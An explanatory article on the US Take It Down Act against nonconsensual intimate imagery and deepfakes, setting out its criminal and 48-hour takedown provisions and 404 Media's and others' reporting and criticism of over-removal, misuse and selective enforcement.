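# 404 Media's coverage and criticism of the Take It Down Act

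## 404 Media and what the Take It Down Act requires

The Take It Down Act is a United States federal law against nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images of a person, real or fabricated, shared without their consent. It covers deepfakes, which are images and videos made or altered with AI to show a real person doing something they did not do. President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish such images. Since 19 May 2026, its takedown provision has also required websites and apps to remove reported images within 48 hours of a valid request. 404 Media, a technology news site owned by its reporters, has covered sexual deepfakes since the day it launched, reporting on both the harm they do and the danger of removing too much.

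404 Media began publishing in August 2023. Its four founders, Samantha Cole, Emanuel Maiberg, Jason Koebler and Joseph Cox, had worked together at Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, whose parent company filed for bankruptcy that May. In their launch statement, they described the site as a reader-supported company owned, written and edited by four journalists. Cole and Maiberg do most of its writing on deepfakes, and 404 Media credits Cole as the first journalist to uncover them, in 2017. One launch-day story was about an online community that was using AI to produce sexual images of real people on a massive scale.

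In 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, gave 404 Media one of its annual awards. One reason EFF (2024) cited was 404 Media's investigation of a platform that people were using to generate nonconsensual pornography with AI. The platform made changes to limit abuse after the investigation. By February 2025 EFF was one of about a dozen groups pressing the Senate over the Take It Down Act's takedown provision. EFF gave the award for journalism, and did so before that campaign, so the award is not evidence of 404 Media's view of the Act.

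The law grew out of a case at a school in Aledo, Texas. On 2 October 2023 Elliston Berry, then 14, woke to texts from a friend saying that someone had used AI to turn ordinary social media photos of her and two friends into nudes. Within a day, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported, altered photos of nine girls were going round the school. Berry and her mother, Anna McAdams, campaigned for a federal law, and in June 2024 Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced one. That September Cruz asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cory Booker of New Jersey did so, calling the bill overbroad. After two months of bargaining, Fox (2024) reported in *Booker signs onto amended anti-deepfake bill he previously blocked*, the main changes were that the bill covered more kinds of website and required them to do more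 to tell users about their rights. Neither change narrowed what a person could ask a platform to delete. Booker became a co-sponsor, and the Senate passed the bill on 3 December 2024. Senator Ron Wyden did not block it, but he raised a concern in the Congressional Record, under *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2024), that bad actors could use the takedown system against lawful speech. The House never passed that version. Cruz reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 13 February. The House passed it on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it three weeks later.

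### The criminal part

Section 2 of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to use an online service to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person, under conditions that differ for adults and minors. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime, but the Act does not criminalize making one, however realistic it is. The Act does not define "publish". *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a Congressional Research Service legal summary for members of Congress, notes that a court using the dictionary meaning might decide that sending a picture to one person in a direct message does not count.

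Congress took its definition of an intimate image from the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a 2022 provision that lets victims of NCII sue whoever disclosed the images. An "intimate visual depiction" shows an identifiable person engaging in sexually explicit conduct, or shows their uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple, or sexual fluids on or from their body. A picture taken in a public place counts only if the person did not voluntarily display what it shows or did not consent to the sexual conduct. Under the Act, a person is identifiable if their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, appears in connection with the image.

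The Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate depiction of an identifiable person, made with AI, other software or any other technological means, that a reasonable viewer, looking at it as a whole, could not tell from a real one. This includes altered photographs but would exclude an obvious cartoon. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, law professor Miers (2025) points out that the test does not depend on whether any actual viewer believed the image was real.

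When the image shows an adult, the prosecution must prove more than knowing publication, and it must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt. For a digital forgery, it must show that the person depicted did not consent to publication. For a real image, it must show that the publisher knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the picture was taken or obtained. In both cases, the content must not be something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and it must not be a matter of public concern. The Congressional Research Service interprets "public concern" as a term borrowed from First Amendment case law, where it covers political and social questions and subjects of legitimate news interest. The prosecution must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused psychological, financial,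 reputational or other harm to the person depicted. Agreeing to pose for a picture or sending it to someone privately does not count as consent to its publication.

Two of these tests are less clear than they look. The rule on voluntary exposure concerns "what is depicted", and Miers argues that this could mean the body parts or the sexual activity rather than the particular image. Someone who once sold or posted intimate pictures might then lose protection for every other one. The wording allows this reading, though the result would be odd because sex workers and adult creators are frequent targets of this abuse. Miers also fears that prosecutors could treat general moral offence as the harm. The text gives this less support, because actual harm must fall on the person depicted. If a charge rests on intent instead, the statute doesn't specify whom the publisher must have intended to harm.

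For images of minors, the prosecution must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The tests of consent, privacy, exposure, public concern and harm do not apply. Whatever the age of the person depicted, the Act exempts authorised police and intelligence work; good-faith disclosures for court proceedings, medicine, science or education; reports of unlawful content; attempts to help the person depicted; and people who publish images of themselves. It also excludes material that counts as child pornography under existing federal law, which is punishable under other statutes.

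The maximum prison term for publishing is two years for an image of an adult and three years for an image of a minor. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximums if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. For threats that involve digital forgeries, the maximum is 18 months if the target is an adult and 30 months if the target is a minor. Courts can add fines, and anyone convicted of publishing must also pay restitution and forfeit the proceeds. These limits apply to single offences under this Act. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (September 2026) reports a 15-year sentence, but that case also involved child sexual abuse material and threats of violence.

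### The takedown provision

Under Section 3, the person in an image, or someone authorized to act for them, can send a platform a written removal request without involving a prosecutor or a court. Every covered platform must set up a process for these requests and explain it in plain language. A valid request contains a signature, contact details, enough information for the platform to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The statement should include any information that would help the platform determine this. The statute does not require proof of identity, and as Miers notes, the requester does not have to certify anything under penalty of perjury.

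Once a valid request arrives, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most. The Act provides no extension for difficult cases. In the same period, the platform must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. This duty arguably doesn't cover cropped or edited versions, but Miers still regards it as a soft form of compulsory monitoring, because a platform has to scan its own systems to find duplicates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the takedown provision, tells businesses flatly that they must find and remove identical copies within the 48 hours. It also recommends that platforms give each request an identifying number and use hashing, which gives an image a digital fingerprint so that software can recognise it if someone uploads it again. The statute contains neither measure.

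A covered platform is a website or app that serves the public and either mainly provides a forum for user content or publishes or hosts NCII in the regular course of its business. The FTC lists social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming services as examples. Broadband providers and email services are exempt. Sites that mostly carry content selected by the provider are also exempt if any chat or comment function is incidental, which probably covers streaming services and news sites with comment sections. This last exemption does not apply to a site that publishes or hosts NCII as a regular part of its business.

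The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether the takedown provision covers deepfakes. The criminal part has separate offences for intimate visual depictions and digital forgeries, but Section 3, the takedown provision, mentions only intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service explains that a court could infer that Congress left forgeries out of the removal duty. A court could also reason that the duty covers digital forgeries because they are by definition a kind of intimate visual depiction. The second reading seems stronger, and the FTC has adopted it in its guidance. Under that reading, though, it is unclear whether a fake must be indistinguishable from a real image to qualify for removal, because that requirement is part of the definition of a digital forgery.

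A platform that removes an image in good faith, based on circumstances that make unlawful publication apparent, is not liable for any claim over the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act does not give the same protection to a platform that examines a request in good faith and leaves the image up. That platform has to rely on the enforcement clause, under which only a failure to "reasonably comply" is a violation. The FTC treats a violation like a breach of one of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), a notice to businesses, puts the possible civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. An FTC warning letter makes clear that this figure comes from the agency's general powers; it does not appear in the Act. For this Act, Congress extended the FTC's authority to nonprofit organisations, which are usually outside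 it. A platform might defend itself against an FTC case by invoking Section 230 of the Communications Act, which shields online services from many claims over what their users post. The Congressional Research Service considers it an open question whether that defence would succeed.

### Limits that the takedown provision lacks

The table compares what prosecutors need for a conviction over an image of an adult with what a requester needs for a removal.

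| | Criminal part | Takedown provision |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Prosecutors prove its absence for a digital forgery, or an expectation of privacy for a real image | The requester states a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual |
| Voluntary exposure in a public or commercial setting | Rules out the offence | No separate limit; the definition leaves out some images from public places |
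| Matter of public concern | Rules out the offence | No limit |
| Harm | Intended or actual | Not needed |
| Exceptions for police work, courts, medicine and education | Yes | None |
| Who decides | A court, on proof beyond reasonable doubt | The platform, within 48 hours |

The difference arose because Congress took only the definition of an intimate visual depiction from the 2022 civil law. That law's exclusions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern are in a separate list of exceptions to the right to sue. Congress wrote similar limits into the criminal part of the Act but not into the takedown provision. In a joint letter to the Senate, the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) and its co-signers called the criminal exceptions appropriate and warned that without them the takedown system would remove lawful speech. The enacted takedown provision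 still lacks them.

If a reporter posted an explicit photograph that a senator had sent to a junior employee, the public-concern test would probably protect the reporter from prosecution. But the senator could file a removal request, and the platform would have to delete the photograph because it is an intimate depiction published without the senator's consent. For commercial pornography, voluntary exposure in a commercial setting rules out the criminal offence, but the takedown provision depends on consent, which the platform has two days to assess, perhaps with only the requester's statement as evidence.

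EFF went further in opposing the bill, arguing that the takedown provision potentially reaches any image with intimate or sexual content. That reading of the statute is too broad, because the takedown provision, Section 3, uses the same defined term as the criminal part, and a photograph of two clothed people kissing does not meet the definition. The claim makes more sense as a prediction of what platforms will remove, since they have little time to check whether an image fits the definition and face no liability for removing it in good faith.

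It is reasonable to require less proof to remove a post than to convict someone, because losing a post is far less serious than going to prison and a victim cannot wait for a trial while an image spreads. Those reasons do less to explain why a matter of public concern should count in the criminal part of the Act and not in the removal part, or why the person who posted the image has no say in its removal. A defendant can contest every element of the offence in court, but the Act gives a user whose post is removed no counter-notice, the formal reply users can send to contest a removal under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the copyright law of 1998.

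## The objection that takedown requests can remove lawful speech

404 Media's reporters expected a crackdown on sexual deepfakes, and worried about its side effects, before Cruz had introduced his bill. In early 2024, AI-generated images of Taylor Swift in hardcore sexual scenes drew millions of views on Twitter. Within days, Microsoft's chief executive had gone on NBC News, the White House had said it was alarmed, and Twitter had promised to change its moderation. In 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet*, Cole and Maiberg wrote that the abuse was six years old. Making a fake of Swift had at first required thousands of pictures of her face, a powerful computer and a lot of patience, but by 2024 anyone could make one with a free online tool. They announced "a reckoning" but predicted that such images, of celebrities and private people alike, would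 not stop "until something far worse happens".

The two reporters discussed the article on the 404 Media podcast episode *This Is It. The Deepfake Reckoning*. In the episode's description, 404 Media predicts that AI and social media companies will clamp down, and suggests that this "may be an overcorrection" that affects everyone. This forecast was about the industry rather than the bill, which did not exist until months later.

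The worry became more specific in June 2024, when Cruz introduced the bill. 404 Media's *Ted Cruz Wants Platforms To Be Liable for Deepfakes* compared it with FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 law co-sponsored by Cruz that exposed websites to liability over sex trafficking. According to 404 Media, many platforms responded to that law by banning anything that could conceivably break it, with "catastrophic effects on sexual speech and education online". Critics of the Take It Down Act fear the same over-removal, in which platforms delete lawful material to avoid legal risk. In a 404 Media column that month, *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind*, Cole reminded lawmakers that every deepfake involves at least two people, the one whose face appears and the one whose body does, and that the second is almost always a porn worker. Such a law therefore affects sex workers both as victims of deepfakes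 and as makers of much of the lawful material that a cautious platform would delete first.

404 Media commented most directly on the signed Act in *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*, a September 2025 story about a new Michigan law. The Michigan law punishes the people who make deepfakes and expressly exempts platforms. Cole contrasted this with the federal Act and its "extremely short timelines" for handling reports. The rest of the passage reports other people's criticism. Civil liberties and online speech activists called the Act overbroad, and The Verge, a technology news site, argued that the Trump administration's FTC could use it against protected speech. Cole introduced The Verge's argument with "As the Verge pointed out", which suggests agreement.

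404 Media does not appear to have published an editorial on the Act's passage, its signing or the May 2026 deadline, so readers have to infer its criticism from its reporting. The stories show concern about how platforms will react to liability, but not opposition to the law. 404 Media's 2025 podcast episode *Anti-Porn Laws' Real Target Is Free Speech* was about a different bill, although its title sounds like a verdict on the Act.

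### The Bluesky deletion

The 404 Media story that critics of the Act found most useful was about a deletion that happened before the Act became law. On the morning of 24 February 2025, eleven days after the Senate passed the bill, televisions at the Department of Housing and Urban Development in Washington began showing an AI-generated video of Trump sucking Elon Musk's toes, with the words "LONG LIVE THE REAL KING" across it. Trump had called himself a king in a social media post the week before, and Musk was helping him cut the federal workforce. According to 404 Media's *AI Video of Trump Sucking Musk's Toes Blasted on Government Office TVs* (2025), the independent journalist Marisa Kabas posted a recording on the social network Bluesky. Kabas wrote that the video had looped for about five minutes, and that building staff couldn't turn it off and sent people to every floor to unplug the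 televisions. The Washington Post also obtained a recording.

The post went viral, and Bluesky's moderators deleted it the following night. In an email to Kabas, they called the video "non-consensual explicit material" and said she could not use Bluesky to "break the law or cause harm to others". Kabas appealed, arguing that the video was legitimate news and that removing it would help bury the story. Other users reported that Bluesky had deleted their copies too, although some versions stayed up.

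404 Media's *Bluesky Deletes AI Protest Video of Trump Sucking Musk's Toes* conceded that the video was technically nonconsensual AI-generated content, since neither man had agreed to it. But the article argued that platforms have always made exceptions for criticism of powerful people. It cited internal Facebook rules, previously obtained by 404 Media, that allowed a wide range of sexual content mocking politicians. Kabas also had not made the video but was reporting on a protest inside a government building. 404 Media accepted that a company with millions of users and a few dozen employees has to automate much of its moderation and will make mistakes, but still called this deletion a problem, whether it was an accident or the result of strict rules. After the article appeared, Bluesky restored the post, explaining that moderators had applied the policy on non-consensual AI content "strictly"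 and had then reconsidered "the newsworthy context".

404 Media's article does not mention the Take It Down Act, but others soon brought it into the argument over the bill. The Verge's podcast Decoder linked to the article in the show notes for its episode *Why the Take It Down Act is a not a law*, alongside an EFF post whose headline accused Trump of supporting the bill to silence critics.

Bluesky was applying its own rules, and nothing in 404 Media's account suggests that Trump or Musk had complained. The video also seems to fall outside the Act. Bare feet do not make an image intimate under the Act's definition, so the video would qualify only if sucking them counts as sexually explicit conduct. The definition comes from a 2022 civil law, which takes the meaning of that phrase from federal criminal law. The criminal law lists intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic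 abuse, and the lascivious exhibition of the genitals, anus or pubic area. Toe-sucking is lewd, and the video was plainly meant to humiliate, but the conduct it shows is hard to fit into any of those categories. A removal request from either man would probably have been invalid.

Bluesky could lawfully have refused an invalid request, but it would have had to work through those definitions within 48 hours, knowing that a wrong refusal might bring a penalty and a good-faith removal would not. Lawyers are telling companies to take that risk seriously. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the government's first enforcement steps as a "warning shot". Bluesky's moderators classed the video as explicit without any legal pressure to do so. It is a fair guess that a signed legal request would have made them more willing to delete it, though this is one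 case at one small company, and Bluesky did correct its mistake.

Under the Act, Bluesky might not have been able to make this correction. It restored the post because the story was newsworthy, and the takedown provision has no exception for news. If the protesters' video had shown genitals, Bluesky might have had to delete Kabas's report, however important the story was. But it is unclear whether a fake must pass for real to qualify for removal, so an obvious satire with a slogan across it might not qualify.

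### The civil liberties objections

Few of the Act's critics dispute the harm it addresses. Miers calls NCII a serious and gendered harm but also calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The researcher Renée DiResta said on a podcast from Lawfare, a national security law publication, that even some strong supporters of criminal penalties feared over-enforcement by platforms. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* lists people at the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and The Future of Free Speech among the opponents.

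Critics' broadest complaint is about how much material people can get removed. EFF worries that people acting in bad faith will use the definition against speech that is not NCII and "may not even contain sexual content". Edan Kauer, writing for the free speech group FIRE, calls the wording "dangerously vague". The drafters point to the definition they borrowed from existing law, which leaves out non-sexual posts. But people can still ask for such posts to be removed, and the platform has to judge each request.

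#### False requests and the DMCA

Whether people will send false requests depends partly on incentives, and the DMCA offers more than 25 years of experience. Under that law, a platform that receives a notice from a copyright owner must remove the material promptly to keep its protection from liability for what users post. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and must swear, under penalty of perjury, to being authorised to act for the owner. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for the damage this causes, including legal fees. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, after which the platform restores the post in 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. A platform that thinks a notice is bogus can ignore it. It then loses its automatic protection, but the owner still has to prove infringement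 in court.

The takedown provision has none of these checks and no specific penalty for lying in a request. EFF calls it a "one-way censorship ratchet" because it protects platforms that remove posts but not those that refuse bad-faith requests.

People abuse the DMCA despite its checks. In April 2026 someone used a false copyright notice to briefly suppress a news story about a search-engine-optimisation firm, according to *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026), a post on the technology policy blog Techdirt. Techdirt blames the design of the law, under which material is removed on notice and its publisher must "fight through a slow counter-notice process" to restore it. Butler (2026), in *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accuses politicians of using DMCA notices to remove critical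 news from search results. Neither piece measures how common such abuse is, but both involve the kind of target EFF has in mind, journalism that someone powerful or disreputable wants removed.

The comparison is imperfect because a copyright claim can reach almost any text, picture or video, whereas a request under the Act has to concern an intimate image of the person making it, or of someone who authorised them, which leaves fewer plausible lies. There is also a decent argument against copying the counter-notice, because a person who had posted real NCII could use it to put the images back online while the victim looked for a lawyer. That explains why the Act has no automatic restoration, but not why it has no penalty for knowingly false requests, which wouldn't burden honest victims if it applied only to deliberate lies.

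The DMCA also shows why victims want platforms to have a legal duty to remove images. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes research in which X removed AI-generated nudes far more quickly when reports cited copyright than when they cited the platform's own policy. Legal pressure makes platforms act on dishonest requests as well as honest ones.

#### Speed and automated filters

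EFF objects to the 48-hour limit mostly because of its effect on small companies. Large platforms can keep reviewers on duty at weekends, but EFF argues that small apps will have to act too fast to investigate or verify anything. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn similarly says in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* that all the incentives push a platform to "just remove it, remove it, remove it".

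When Cruz introduced the bill, he justified a deadline by saying that victims met "a closed door" at Snapchat unless a member of Congress intervened for them, and that it should not take a politician to have such images removed. This is a good argument for a short deadline in ordinary cases, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the Act offers no extra time for doubtful ones.

The need for speed leads platforms to automate removals, and critics distrust automated filters because software is poor at judging context. Kate Ruane, a lawyer who directs CDT's Free Expression Project, told 404 Media in June 2024 that without perfect detection technology there would be "a lot of guessing" by social media companies and disproportionate censorship, especially of marginalised groups. Ruane feared that platforms would end up banning any edited video, which would include nearly everything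 on TikTok. Her warning applies to a law that requires platforms to find deepfakes themselves. Under the Act as passed, the process starts with a request, and platforms then need only make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies, which software can do without guessing whether an image is fake.

Copy-matching, however, can repeat a mistaken removal. If a platform wrongly removes one post, the software will look for the same file elsewhere, including in a journalist's account of the dispute. The Bluesky episode gives some idea of the effect, since Kabas and several other users lost their copies of the video.

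#### Encrypted messages

EFF's campaign page *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Will Censor Legal Speech Without Helping Victims* also warned that the bill would weaken encryption. The problem is that the bill exempts email but not private messaging. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reads the Act as covering both messaging platforms and cloud storage. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it cannot look for a reported image or its copies. To comply in full, the company would have to scan pictures on users' phones before they are sent, or give up the encryption.

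The Act does not expressly exempt encrypted services, but it leaves them some room for a defence. A private messaging app might argue that it does not mainly provide a forum for user content, or that "reasonable" efforts do not include breaking its encryption. The FTC's list of covered services includes messaging, which makes the first argument harder. Becca Branum, Ruane's colleague at CDT, told K-12 Dive, an education news site, that the bill was a "missed opportunity" to help victims, and gave privacy as one of her reasons.

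#### Adult and LGBTQ content

When Trump signed the Act, The Boston Globe's *President Trump signs Take It Down Act, addressing nonconsensual deepfakes* reported fears that legal pornography, LGBTQ content and criticism of the government could be removed. A year later, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called the takedown mandate "extremely abusable" and said queer and trans people and sex workers were most at risk. According to the same post, the mandate should also do a lot of good for victims who dread what a search for their name will bring up.

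Under the Act, only the people depicted can request removal, so someone who merely disapproves of a gay couple's erotic video has no right to have it taken down. But a harasser can claim to be the performer or the performer's agent, and the Act does not require proof of identity. Sites that publish adult material are preparing for requests without such proof. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, for example, asks only for the four items that the Act lists. A studio can check a claim fairly easily against its signed releases, but a social network that hosts a performer's promotional clips usually has no such records and must decide within two days.

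#### Trump's remark

On 4 March 2025, eight days after the toe-sucking video played in the housing department, Trump praised the bill in a speech to Congress. "I'm going to use that bill for myself too, if you don't mind," he said, adding that nobody gets treated worse online. Critics have quoted the line ever since. He may have been joking, and the Act gives a president only the same right as anyone else to request the removal of intimate images of himself, which most posts about Trump don't contain. But the remark shows that the president who signed the Act thought of it, at least for a moment, as a remedy for rude treatment in general. That matters more because he also has influence over the agency that enforces it.

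### Over-removal under a British law

The best recent example of over-removal in 404 Media's reporting involves a different kind of law, in the United Kingdom. On 6 November 2026, changes to the country's Crime and Policing Act made it a crime to possess or publish pornography that shows strangulation or suffocation, or certain kinds of incest roleplay. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Cole (2026), in *UK Sex Workers Wake Up to Sites Purging Their Content*, called the law "vague and overbroad" and reported how the clip-selling site Clips4Sale responded that day.

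Sophia Truee, a British creator whose videos show her alone, talking to the camera, told Cole that Clips4Sale had removed 392 of her 506 videos. The site marked them as needing edits without explaining what was wrong. Another creator, Madame Caramel, had 198 of 900 clips left, and a third counted 931 restricted clips. In replies to creators who appealed, Clips4Sale called the restriction "a precautionary measure" that did not necessarily mean a clip broke the law or the site's rules.

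These figures are the creators' own counts, and no court or regulator has ruled on whether the clips were legal. Cole's headline uses the word "purge", while the company's messages say it is hiding clips from British buyers until staff can review them. The British law threatens people with prison over whole categories of content, so a site has reason to act before anyone complains, whereas the American takedown provision applies to one image at a time and only after a request. The response to uncertainty still carries over. Clips4Sale could not quickly tell which clips were illegal, so it hid those it was unsure of and left the review for later. Its creators could at least edit and resubmit their work, which the Take It Down Act does not require American platforms to allow.

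### Misuse since May 2026

News coverage appears to contain no documented case of someone using the takedown provision to remove lawful speech since it took effect. When the deadline passed, the advocates quoted in Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) were instead worried that companies would fail to remove content the law covers, and expected that someone would have to take them to court before they complied properly.

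No case of abuse is known after six months, which is some evidence against the critics who confidently predicted it, but limited evidence because abuse is hard to see. The Act does not require platforms to tell users why a post was removed, or to publish how many requests they receive and refuse. For this reason, Techdirt asked platforms on the day the provision took effect to add these requests to the transparency reports that many of them already publish. The government's records will mostly cover the opposite problem, images that stayed up too long, because the FTC (2026) has set up a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for making them. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that criticised the bill but considers it significant legislation, hopes that the risks never materialise and wants Congress to be ready to act if they do. Without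 figures on removals, Congress would have to rely on users like Kabas, who noticed a deletion, objected in public and had a news site willing to write about it.

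## The case for the law and the dispute over enforcement

Supporters of the Act worry less about platforms deleting posts by mistake than about platforms leaving images online for months. Cruz made that case at a hearing in Dallas on 26 June 2024, officially recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN* (2025). The witnesses included two 15-year-old girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, the latter from Westfield, New Jersey. Both had become victims of AI-generated sexual images in October 2023, nearly 2,000 miles apart, and they met in person for the first time at the hearing. Berry said she was "just 14 when I felt my future was ruined", according to FOX 4's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes new legislation*. Cruz listed similar cases at schools in Illinois, Washington, California and Florida, where some of the girls were 12 and 13.

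Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, told the hearing that Snapchat had not answered her online requests or a warrant from the sheriff's department. It removed the accounts and images only after Cruz's office reached the company, eight and a half months later. "If we had been Taylor Swift, they would have come down immediately," she said, in testimony quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Revenge Porn Victims, Experts Share Powerful Testimony During Hearing in Dallas*. Her testimony is a strong argument for a legal duty with a deadline. But by her account Snapchat had already ignored one legal demand, the warrant, so a deadline helps victims only if platforms expect to be penalized for missing it.

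Adults described the same trouble. Hollie Toups, another Texan, had been trying for more than ten years to get intimate images of herself off the internet. Andrea Powell, an advocate who works with survivors, told the committee about Breeze Liu, whose images had spread to more than 800 web addresses. Microsoft Asia still hosted over 140 of them. Powell said victims typically have to find every copy themselves and ask each site to "take mercy" on them. Cruz called removal critical for victims who want to stop every copy from spreading, especially those who may not know who first posted the image.

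When the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), which campaigns against image-based sexual abuse, began calling for new laws in 2013, only three states made sharing NCII a crime. By May 2025, 49 did, according to CCRI's president, the law professor Mary Anne Franks. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, counts all 50. But many of these laws do not cover AI-generated images. They also mostly punish the person who shares a picture, who may live in another state, while Section 230 protects the platform. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) gives these gaps as the reason for a federal law.

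Supporters had some evidence that a legal duty would work. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act Now Law!*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, compares the takedown provision to copyright law, "which means we already know it works". The University of Michigan audit of X, in which copyright reports worked far better than reports under the site's own policy, supports this claim. Indicator, a newsletter on online deception, took the audit as evidence that legally required removal works even on X. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because a copyright owner can sue a platform that ignores a notice, whereas the Act gives victims no right to sue over an ignored removal request and they have to rely on the FTC.

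More than 120 organisations backed the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). They included the Fraternal Order of Police, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and RAINN, the largest American organisation against sexual violence. In the White House's *President Trump Signs TAKE IT DOWN Act into Law*, the National Center says the Act closes a gap for images of minors that fall outside existing definitions of child sexual abuse material, and the president of the National Organization for Women also welcomes it. Melania Trump championed the bill, but it also had supporters on the left. Will Oremus of The Washington Post reported that the law professors Zephyr Teachout and Tim Wu spoke in favour of it, and that Teachout thought it would survive a First Amendment challenge. Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and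 X supported it, as did Snap, whose silence in the Berry case had been the sponsors' main example.

### The split among victims' advocates

CCRI had wanted a federal crime of this kind for more than a decade, but it still objected to the bill. Franks explained why on the Lawfare podcast in May 2025 (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies*). She called the takedown provision a "poison pill", though she described the criminal provisions as narrow, clear and better than most state laws. Much of their wording came from the SHIELD Act, an earlier bill that CCRI had promoted.

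Franks did have one complaint about the criminal part, which exempts anyone who publishes an intimate image "of himself or herself". She thinks Congress meant this for people who share their own selfies, but the wording doesn't require the publisher to be the only person in the picture. A man who films himself having sex with a girlfriend and later posts the video could claim the exemption. A court might well reject that claim, because accepting it would excuse much of the conduct Congress set out to punish. CCRI raised the problem repeatedly with the sponsors, but they left the wording alone.

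Franks objects to the takedown provision mainly because it could fail victims. The Act sets no penalty for false requests, so she expects "a torrent of bad faith complaints" that a platform's staff would have to work through before reaching the real ones. A company on good terms with the administration could also ignore requests altogether, leaving victims with nobody to enforce the promised removal within two days. Franks would drop the provision and pursue broader changes to Section 230 instead. In a statement that Gizmodo quoted, CCRI called the provision "highly susceptible to misuse" and probably counterproductive for victims.

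Others who work with victims shared some of these doubts. The National Network to End Domestic Violence warns in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* that vague or malicious reports could strain moderators, and that platforms might start scanning survivors' private messages. Oremus reported that backers had tried to calm the fear about scanning by explaining that they intended the bill only for public-facing forums. But the FTC's guidance lists messaging among the services the Act may cover.

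Becca Branum of CDT, also on the podcast, was less willing than Franks to give up on removal. She called the power to demand removal "extraordinarily powerful" for victims and wanted courts and the FTC to interpret the provision carefully. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, who had worked on content moderation at Facebook, pointed out that many victims don't want a court case and simply want the picture gone. He expected the provision to get some NCII removed, but left open whether that would justify losing other material. This is a fair reply to Franks's claim that the provision is counterproductive, because even a badly run system may help people who previously got no answer. It doesn't address her worry about platforms that have no reason to comply.

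Franks was also suspicious of how easily the bill passed. Narrower bills had failed almost every year since 2016, often because civil liberties groups or Republicans called them too broad, and then a much broader one won nearly every vote in Congress. Conner gave a more ordinary explanation, that AI had brought the problem into local schools and the bill tackled one piece of it rather than social media as a whole.

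The technology companies' support also has two explanations. Branum suggested that the bill was cheaper to comply with than the Kids Online Safety Act, a rival proposal that would have made platforms redesign their services. Conner noted that Facebook already banned most intimate imagery. A year later, Franks told Lauren Feiner (2026), in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* in The Verge, that she feared companies weren't angry about the law "because they know it's never actually going to be used against them". She also feared it would be "a paper tiger" for the worst offenders and a weapon against unpopular sites such as Wikipedia.

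### Selective enforcement

The fullest version of that fear, which Cole later cited at 404 Media, appeared in The Verge in March 2025. Adi Robertson's *The Take It Down Act isn’t a law, it’s a weapon* argues that the Trump administration uses laws "as bargaining chips or ammunition", so companies in its favour can ignore the Act and companies out of favour cannot. The usual debate over how much lawful speech to risk for the sake of victims assumes that the government will make platforms protect them in return. In Robertson's view, the Act would harm the public's speech without providing that protection.

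Robertson's test case is X, which had spread the fake images of Taylor Swift and cut much of its moderation staff. Its owner, Elon Musk, was at the time running a government cost-cutting operation with apparent power over the FTC's budget. Robertson asks why the FTC would step in if X ignored the Act. Meta and TikTok had also won some favour with Trump, but Wikipedia had not. If trolls flooded Wikipedia with deepfakes, the FTC could open a punitive investigation. The administration might also threaten Apple over encrypted messages and drop the matter if Apple built more factories in the United States. Robertson accepts that prosecutors could still use the Act's criminal provisions well against individual offenders.

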